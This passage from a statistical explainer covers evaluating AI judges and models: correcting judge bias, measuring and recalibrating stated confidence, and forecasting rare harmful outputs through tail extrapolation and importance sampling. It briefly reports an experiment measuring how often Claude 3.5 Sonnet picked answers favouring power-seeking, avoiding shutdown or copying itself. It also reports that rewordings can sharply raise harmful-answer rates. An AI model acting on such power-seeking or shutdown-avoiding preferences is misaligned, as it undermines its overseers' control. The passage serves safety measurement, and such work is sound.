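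In biology, the shared correction made the comparison much worse than no correction. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The correction applied the 99% rate to both models, so it counted the judge's extra rejections of Gemma 3's correct reasoning as wrong answers. The resulting interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using Gemma 4 31B as the judge produced the same pattern, with an estimate of −21.8.

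Prediction-powered inference got the sign right in biology, but its interval did not contain the true difference. It used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. Doubling the number of labels gave an estimate of +14.2, still too high, with an interval from 9.0 to 19.5. The judge's J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09, so the tuned estimate for that model was close to the plain average of its labels. Much of the error there probably arose because the labelled third was unusual, which would also explain why both judges led to similar errors.

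An AI judge can estimate the difference between two models accurately even when both individual scores are wrong. On law questions, the models' true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%, but the estimates from Mistral Large's raw verdicts were 72.3% and 69.8%. The two errors were almost equal, so the estimated difference of 2.5 points was close to the true difference of 2.6 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a shared correction. A large difference is a clear warning, as it was in biology. But in maths, the interval for the difference included zero, and the shared correction still produced a confident but false result.

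Such checks also need labels from both models, which sharing was meant to avoid. To detect the drop from 80% to 70% in the running example with 80% probability, an evaluator would need about 290 good outputs from each model, and finding them would take more than 400 labels per model. With 400 labels for the new model, the evaluator could estimate its failure rate directly, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Sharing a correction therefore makes most sense when an evaluator has checked a judge once on a family of similar models and expects to reuse it many times.

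### When the labels are not representative

Prediction-powered inference also fails if the human labels are not a random sample of the cases that matter. People may decline to rate disturbing outputs, or the raters may be younger than the users of the product. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, correct for both problems by giving under-represented cases more weight. Their estimate of an average rating is

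p̂ = (average of μ(x) over the target cases) + (average of w(x)(y − μ(x)) over the labelled cases).

Here x describes the content and the rater, y is the human rating, and μ(x) is a model's prediction of that rating. The weight w(x) is how often x occurs in the target population divided by how often it occurs among the completed ratings. If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to the model-assisted estimator.

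For example, suppose half of a chatbot's conversations are ordinary, with a failure rate of 10%, and half are sensitive, with a failure rate of 50%. The true overall failure rate is 30%. Raters skip many of the sensitive conversations, so the labelled sample is 80% ordinary and 20% sensitive, and its failure rate is 18%. The weights that correct this are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for ordinary conversations and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for sensitive ones.

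Suppose the model predicts 10% for ordinary conversations and 30% for sensitive ones, so its average over the target is 0.20. The residuals average zero in the ordinary group and 0.20 in the sensitive group. The weighted correction is 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, which brings the estimate to 0.30. If the predictions were right and the weights wrong, the residuals would average zero in both groups and the estimate would again be 0.30. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it needs only one of its two models to be correct. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. For example, with these predictions and weights of 1, it is 0.24.

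Guerdan and colleagues get their predictions partly by prompting an AI judge to rate as a person with particular characteristics would, such as a given age or level of education. These "persona" ratings do not have to be accurate, because they are only one input to a model trained on real human ratings. They tested the method on fully simulated data and on partly simulated data based on two existing sets of human ratings, PRISM and DICES, controlling how unrepresentative the labels were and how good the persona ratings were. Their intervals kept the intended coverage under more severe sampling bias than did intervals from prediction-powered methods, which assume that whether a rating is missing does not depend on the rater or the content.

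Real evaluators have to estimate both the weights and the predictions without knowing how the bias arose. The method assumes that the recorded characteristics of raters and content explain every relevant difference between the labelled cases and the target. If people who skip a disturbing conversation would have rated it more harshly than similar people who stay, neither model can learn this from the completed ratings. Large weights also make the estimate noisy, because a few labels represent many cases. If raters skip every conversation of some kind, there are no labels of that kind to weight.

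## Measuring and correcting a model's stated confidence

An AI judge can state how likely an answer is to be correct as well as giving a yes/no verdict, and a model that answers questions can do the same for its own answers. A developer could then accept high-confidence answers and send the rest to a person. This is only safe if the confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers with a stated confidence of 80% are correct.

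### Reliability diagrams and binned error

One answer cannot show whether 80% was the right number, so evaluators sort answers into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident one lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

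ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |average confidence in bin k − accuracy in bin k|.

Suppose a model is right on 85% of 600 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, and on 66% of 400 answers with an average confidence of 0.70. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.076.

ECE is biased, even though it uses only observed averages and assumes no particular curve. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, all with confidence near 80%, and an evaluator splits them into ten equal bins. As in the running example, the accuracy in a bin of 100 has a standard error of 0.04, so its average distance from 0.80 is about 0.032. ECE takes the absolute value of each deviation, so chance deviations cannot cancel between bins, and the model's ECE is about 3% instead of zero. With twenty bins of 50 answers, it is about 4.5%. The bias nearly vanishes when the true error is large. If the same model were right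 only 70% of the time, its ECE with ten bins would average just over 10%, very close to the true error of 10%.

Binning can also make the estimated error too low. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 85%, and the other half have a confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 75%. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the estimate misses an error of 10 points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can never overstate the true error when data are unlimited, and that it can miss almost all of it. This is a particular problem for a model whose confidence can take any value, because errors can cancel inside any bin, however narrow. For an image classifier that they had recalibrated with a fitted curve, the estimated error was about 2% with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Part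 of the increase could be chance error, which also grows with the number of bins.

An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the ECE alone whether it is too high or too low. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models with known errors and found that the best number of bins increases with the sample size. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less bias than bins of equal width. They also tested whether the bias affects decisions by choosing among three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers. They selected the best method for three of the ten when they used the usual ECE, and for seven when they used a version that sets the number of bins automatically. The best method was itself identified by a model-based estimate, using smooth curves fitted to the data.

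### Removing the chance error

For squared errors, evaluators can subtract the expected chance error from each bin. Kumar and colleagues study an estimator from weather forecasting that replaces each squared gap with

(average confidence − accuracy)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (nₖ − 1).

If a bin of 100 answers has an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.84, the squared gap is 0.0016. Subtracting the correction of 0.0014 leaves about 0.0002. If the accuracy were 0.83, the result would be slightly negative. Averaged over many samples, the positive and negative errors cancel.

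This cancellation also reduces the amount of data needed. Without the correction, each bin adds about 1/n to the estimate by chance, so B bins add about B/n. With the correction, the errors in different bins partly offset one another and total about √B/n. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 therefore multiplies the required sample by about 10 instead of 100. The absolute gaps in the ordinary ECE have no equally simple correction, but an evaluator can estimate their chance error by simulation and subtract it. Neither correction reveals errors that cancel within a bin.

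Smooth calibration error measures calibration without grouping answers into bins. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) averages the gap between outcome and confidence over nearby confidence values, giving closer ones more weight. Unlike a binned estimate, the result doesn't jump when a small change in confidence would move an answer into another bin. The method also chooses how wide a range to average over. Some smoothing error must remain, because any such average can hide differences between nearby values.

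### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q. Log loss, the average of −log of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

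The Brier score is a plain average over answers, so it needs no bins and chance variation does not bias it. It measures more than calibration, because only the first term above is the squared calibration error. The second term depends on how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24.

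*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence. That alone does not show that the five are badly calibrated, because the model that always states 60% would also score worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show bad calibration, because the second term of the Brier score can never exceed 0.25. Its squared calibration error must therefore be at least 0.117, which means a typical gap of at least 34 points between stated confidence and accuracy.

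The second term matters less when an evaluator compares confidence before and after a correction. If the correction never maps two different confidence values to the same one, the term stays the same, so the change in the Brier score is an unbiased estimate of the change in squared calibration error. Small improvements are still hard to detect. If a correction lowers every confidence from 0.83 to the true accuracy of 0.80, the Brier score falls by 0.0009 on average, but with 1,000 answers the standard error of that difference is 0.0008.

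### Four ways to correct confidence

All four common methods use a labelled sample to learn a map from stated to corrected confidence.

**Temperature scaling** divides the logit of the confidence by one fitted number, T. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.80 becomes 0.67. It needs very few labels, and for image classifiers in 2017 it matched or beat more complex methods. It assumes that the model is overconfident or underconfident in the same way on both sides of 50%, and it cannot move a single stated probability across 50%. A small model that is nearly always confident and usually wrong therefore stays overconfident. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced Gemma3-1B's ECE on ARC, a set of science questions, only from 0.687 to 0.262. That is about what would remain if every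 confidence were 50% and the model were right a quarter of the time.

**Platt scaling**, which John Platt published in 1999, adds a second number. The corrected confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a × logit(p) + b))).

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and 70% of the time when it states 99%. Platt scaling can fit both points, with a = 0.35 and b = −0.78, but temperature scaling cannot. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Gemma3-1B to 0.030. However, it assumes that accuracy follows a logistic curve, and with very few labels the slope a can fall to almost zero, which gives every answer almost the same confidence.

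**Histogram binning** replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin in the labelled sample. It is the simple estimator of the four and assumes only that answers in the same bin are similar enough to share one accuracy estimate. Each bin needs its own labels. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 labels in a bin and 13 with ten. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide, sets the minimum at ten labels per bin.

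**Isotonic regression** assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It sorts the labelled answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the more confident group is less accurate. Four equal-sized groups with accuracies of 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 would get corrected confidences of 0.6, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.9. The size of each group depends on the data, and some groups can be tiny. If the three most confident answers all happen to be right, they may form a group with a corrected confidence of 100%. Merging also leaves a developer fewer confidence levels at which to set a threshold. In *Provable Limits*, isotonic regression reduced about 20 levels to five on average.

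*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares all four maps on the stated confidence of two small language models. It fits each map on half of the answers and calculates the ECE on the other half.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
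| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |

Platt scaling did best on the two sets of open-ended questions and about as well as temperature scaling on MMLU, where histogram binning made calibration worse. Other 2026 studies mostly agree. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports the lowest error for Platt scaling in five of six comparisons, and unstable results for isotonic regression with few labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combines the scores of several AI judges, finds that isotonic regression overfits when those scores take only a few distinct values. The choice of method matters less with more labels. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with histogram binning or isotonic regression changed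 the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

### Fitting a curve and then binning it

Kumar and colleagues wanted the small data needs of a fitted curve and the measurable error of histogram binning. Their scaling-binning method splits the labelled sample into three parts:

1. On the first part, it fits a curve such as Platt's.
2. On the second, it chooses B bins that each contain the same number of the curve's outputs.
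3. On the third, it averages the curve's outputs in each bin. Every future answer in that bin gets this average as its confidence.

The last step is more precise because it averages the curve's outputs instead of the labels. Labels are 0 or 1, so at 80% accuracy their standard deviation is 0.4. If a bin covers outputs from 0.78 to 0.82, their standard deviation is about 0.012. With ten answers in the bin, the standard error is 0.126 for the average label and 0.004 for the average output.

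To reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, histogram binning needs a sample that grows as B/ε², while scaling-binning needs one that grows as 1/ε² + B, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 bins and ε = 0.02, these expressions equal 250,000 and 2,600, though they describe rates of growth, not actual numbers of labels. The difference arises because histogram binning estimates B separate accuracies from noisy labels, whereas scaling-binning uses the labels only to fit the curve's few parameters and then needs only a few answers per bin.

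Binning the curve makes its error measurable. The corrected model can output only B values, so an evaluator with fresh labels can compare each value with the accuracy of the answers that receive it, without averaging over different values, which can conceal error. Binning can also reduce the error. In one simulation, the true accuracy differed from a logistic curve by 2 points, up or down at random. These deviations mostly cancelled within bins, and binning reduced the squared calibration error to about a fifth of the curve's.

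Scaling-binning does not correct errors in the curve that span a whole bin. If the curve is 5 points too high throughout a bin, the bin's average is also 5 points too high. In this respect scaling-binning is a model-based estimator, and its guarantee depends on some curve of the chosen type fitting well. Adding the average residual to each bin, as in a model-assisted estimator, would turn the method back into histogram binning if the same answers were used for both averages, because the average output plus the average residual equals the average label.

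Kumar and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with 1,000 labelled images and 100 bins. Its error was 35% lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10 and nearly five times lower on ImageNet. The two methods did about equally well on ImageNet with five bins, and histogram binning did better in one CIFAR-10 test with few bins. This fits the theory, because when there are few bins, each bin already has plenty of labels.

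### Corrections on unfamiliar tasks

In all of these comparisons, the labelled and test answers came from the same source. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, also tried corrections on different data. They took confidence from the probabilities that language models gave to the tokens (pieces of text) in their answers to maths questions. When the labelled and test answers came from the same data set, about 50 labels were enough for a substantial improvement, and isotonic regression usually beat temperature scaling. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, a difficult set, isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.622 to 0.064, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.091. Temperature scaling did much better on these token probabilities than on stated confidence because it spread probability over the model's whole vocabulary, which can lower the chosen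 token's probability below 50%.

They then applied each fitted map unchanged to another data set or model. The table shows the change in ECE, and negative numbers are improvements. The Qwen model is Qwen3-4B. GSM8K is an easier data set.

| Fitted on | Used on | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
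| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |

Llama answered 82% of GSM8K questions correctly but only 35% of GSMHard questions. A correction fitted on GSMHard therefore lowers the model's confidence far too much on GSM8K. One fitted on GSM8K lowers it too little on GSMHard, but still helps. Fitting only one parameter, as temperature scaling does, did not protect against this change in accuracy. Across all eight transfers in the study, isotonic regression did clearly better in five and temperature scaling in two.

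The ranking is different for AI judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked eight small judges how likely another model's answers were to be correct, on eight tasks ranging from maths to summarisation. They fitted each map on 24 labelled answers from one task and tested it on 24 answers from another, for 448 combinations of judge and tasks. They also fitted maps on 16 labels from the new task itself. Before correction, the Brier score averaged 0.414. The last row of the table is derived from the formula for the Brier score, not taken from the study.

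| Correction | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt, labels from another task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic, labels from another task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature, labels from another task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt, 16 labels from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature, 16 labels from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |
| Stating 50% for every answer | 0.250 | |

Temperature scaling looks best, but this may be because its most extreme correction is to move every confidence to 50%. For these judges, that alone would have removed most of the excess error (last row), and only one method did better on average, by a small margin. Platt scaling can produce larger errors. In a fifth of the fits, its slope was close to zero, so it assigned every answer a confidence roughly equal to the accuracy on the old task. If that accuracy was 10% and the accuracy on the new task is 70%,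 the Brier score is 0.21 + 0.60² = 0.57.

The results for a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more encouraging, though they cover only that one model. Its uncorrected score was 0.232, and Platt scaling with labels from another task raised this to 0.284. With 16 labels from the new task, Platt scaling lowered the score to 0.180 and made no transfer worse.

Without labels from the new task, no method can guarantee calibration. Afrin and Shihab show this with a judge that gives every answer the same confidence. If its true accuracy could be either 25% or 75%, the unlabelled answers look the same in both cases, and any corrected confidence will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. The difference in the judge's accuracy between the old and new tasks is not a reliable warning either. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09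 to 0.55), and measuring it also takes labels from the new task. Afrin and Shihab used this difference to build a test that could reject a calibration map transferred from the old task, but in simulations with 1,024 labels per task, it detected only 13% of the maps that were off by more than 10 points.

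## Estimating the rate of rare harmful outputs

Answers given with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 99% are still wrong one time in a hundred. Developers need to know about far lower rates for the most harmful outputs, because people send language models billions of prompts a day. At that volume, a rate of one in a million produces thousands of harmful outputs daily. Ordinary tests are too small to find such rare failures, so the plain average of their results is usually zero.

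### The rule of three

A test without failures still limits how high the failure rate can be. If the true rate is p, then n independent random trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, log(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This "rule of three" is a one-sided version of the exact binomial interval. Zero failures in 1,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to 4.7/n.

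The bound doesn't require a curve or fitted distribution, but it is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and finds no failures. Treating these as 100,000 trials gives a bound of 0.003%. But if one prompt in 2,000 always produces a harmful output and the others never do, the true rate is 0.05%, and 61% of such tests will find no failures. It is therefore safer to use the number of prompts as n than the number of outputs.

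Scoring must also be extremely accurate at these rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer, so judge errors could explain part of the increase.

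The hardest condition to meet is that the test prompts resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real prompts are of a kind missing from the test, and the model fails on a tenth of those. The overall failure rate would be 0.1%, but even three million test prompts without a failure would not reveal it. Small differences in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

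### Extrapolating from each prompt's risk

A single pass/fail score doesn't distinguish a prompt that produces a harmful output once in 100 attempts from one that does so once in a billion, because both will usually pass. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's chance of producing a harmful output, which they call the elicitation probability. They then measure how quickly this probability rises among the riskiest test prompts and extrapolate to a much larger number of prompts.

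They begin by converting each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of 0.0001% becomes a score of −2.63, 0.01% becomes −2.22 and 50% becomes 0.37. Because a score can take any value, an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

They then take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a is negative. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

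ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.

In terms of probabilities, this is −log pₙ = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a), so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts produces a line that gives an elicitation probability of 0.0001% for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 0.01% for the riskiest in 1,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. Three more tenfold increases give 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt in a million is 10^(−1.19), or 6.5%.

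The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a high value ψ is

1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ exp(−(ψ − μ)/β),

and the logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line with slope −1/β. The theory does not establish that elicitation scores belong to this family. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's loss falls steadily with the logarithm of computing power. They compare searching more prompts for the riskiest one to training for longer. This is a reason to try the Gumbel family, but the case for it has to come from experiments.

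### How large the forecast errors were

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- the worst-prompt risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts;
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%;
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful output when each of n prompts gets one answer, or 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

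For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate from token probabilities without sampling. They fitted the tail to 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the results for at least 10,000 prompts. Other experiments measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. These used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give an assistant.

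The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which is the same as fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
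| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel tail did better throughout, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. About 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten. If that share and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Forecasts improved with larger tests, and 86% of those made from 900 prompts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

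The Gumbel forecasts for dangerous information were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecasts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model too early. The log-normal fit probably does badly because typical prompts largely determine it, while the forecast depends on the most unusual ones.

That makes it a fairly weak baseline. A simpler alternative is to report the highest elicitation probability found in the test. Jones and colleagues compared this with their forecasts in a smaller experiment, sampling answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecasting for up to 10,000 prompts. The Gumbel forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average and the test maximum by a factor of about 3. Using the test maximum assumes no increase beyond the test, so this comparison is better evidence that extrapolation improves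 the forecasts.

### Importance sampling

Measuring an elicitation probability is also a rare-event problem. If a prompt produces a harmful output once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples will contain none 95% of the time. Importance sampling instead draws outputs from another distribution, Q, in which harmful ones are common. It then weights each output x by its probability under the original distribution, P, divided by its probability under Q:

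p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where k is the number of samples and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The expected value is Σ Q(x) h(x) P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) h(x), the harmful share under P. If 100 of 500 samples are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000.

The estimate is unbiased for any Q that can produce every harmful output. A poor choice of Q makes the estimate less precise, just as a poor model makes a model-assisted estimate less precise.

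Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made an early comparison of importance sampling and activation extrapolation, which uses a model's internal activations. They gave random strings of tokens to small language models with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The true rates, measured on 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model.

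Importance sampling involves searching for inputs that make the token more likely, but activation extrapolation can be used without finding any. The main version splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other. This turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share that would produce the token. The estimate is model-based because it assumes the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. A cruder version fits a normal curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

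Wu and Hilton compared the methods using the loss p/q − log(p/q) − 1, where p is the true rate and q is the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table shows average losses.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
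| Importance sampling, positions treated separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, though its loss of 1.5 is still equal to that of an estimate about four times too low or 11 times too high. With many more samples, the estimates from recombined activations improved, then levelled off at a higher loss than importance sampling's. Wu and Hilton attribute this plateau to the independence assumption. They remain interested in activation methods because a search for inputs that produce the output can fail completely. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random would make that output's probability easy to estimate.

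### Work since 2024

The losses in the table make all the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not know. They did so partly because the loss is infinite when an estimate is zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and recombined activations gave estimates that were too high.

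Their own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of simulated activations get past a first threshold, 10% of those get past a second, and so on for six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method draws the activations from a fitted distribution, so it also depends on a model, and a mismatch in that distribution's tails caused some serious underestimates. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than recombined activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, recombined activations did better because their errors were mostly overestimates.

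Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers, using a deliberately less safe version of the model as Q. They matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But this comparison is only weak evidence that the method works for the rarest outputs. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, 10,000 ordinary samples have a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer, and the researchers excluded such cases. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

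An unbiased estimate can still be too low in almost every study. Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of one in 10,000, and half of that probability comes from one kind of answer that the less safe model produces once in 100,000 samples. With 500 samples, 99.5% of studies will miss that kind and estimate about half the true rate. The other 0.5% will give an estimate of about 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

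In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt sampling methods from statistical physics to estimate how often a model produces rare kinds of complete text, with confidence intervals for the rates. They tested the methods on a small model that writes children's stories, estimating, for example, how often a story is unusually hard to read. They suggest using such estimates for a few prompts as inputs to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

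### Three tails through the same thousand prompts

Even exact elicitation probabilities for 1,000 prompts would not determine the risk among a million. In the earlier example, the score ψ rises by 0.41 between the riskiest prompt in 100 and the riskiest in 1,000. Using the Gumbel family means assuming that ψ rises by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the other two families in extreme value theory, these increases can shrink, so that ψ approaches a ceiling, or grow. The table compares equal increases with increases that halve or double each time.

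| | Steps halve | Steps equal (Gumbel) | Steps double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest prompt in 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Riskiest in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Riskiest in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Riskiest in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 45% |
| Riskiest in a million | 0.16% | 6.5% | 97% |
| Expected harmful outputs, a million prompts answered once | 0.4 | 1.3 | 17 |

The outer columns differ by a factor of about 600 when extrapolated a thousandfold beyond the test, but ten scores are too few to distinguish them. The parameter that separates the three families has a standard error of about 1/√10, or 0.32, when estimated from ten values, and halving or doubling the steps changes it by only 0.30. For the third-riskiest prompt in the test, the outer columns differ by a factor of about two, while chance typically changes that prompt's probability by a factor of three or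 more.

A tail can also change abruptly beyond the tested range. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 belongs to an unusual type on which the model fails half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of these, and no check of fit could then reveal them. A million prompts would include about 50 of them, which would produce about 25 harmful outputs.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test, and that a test may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They mainly reply that the forecasts worked on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, where they could check the results. They expect forecasts for billions of prompts to work too, because this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. They also suggest testing which family fits best, adding uncertainty estimates and updating the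 forecast during deployment.

The checks are evidence against the most extreme alternatives. But at a million prompts, the first two columns differ by 1.6 orders of magnitude, about the average error for dangerous information, so errors of that size could hide a bend in the tail. In a related experiment on choosing between two prompt-writing models, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated, which is the pattern shrinking steps would produce. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, so the experiments did not test what happens when users change their behaviour.

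Angell and colleagues report that estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded prompts predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This tests extrapolation to a set only about twice as large, and a random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

### Reporting a bound and a forecast together

The rule of three also applies to elicitation probabilities. After 1,000 random prompts, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of all prompts are riskier than the riskiest one tested. Without an assumption about the tail, each of those could fail every time, so the upper bound on the overall rate stays at about 0.3%. Anything lower comes from the tail model, and a report can make this visible by listing the estimates with their assumptions:

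| Estimate | Harmful outputs per million prompts | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Counted bound (95%) | Up to 3,000 | Random, representative prompts and correct scores |
| Tail forecast | 1.3 | The same, accurate elicitation probabilities and a Gumbel tail |
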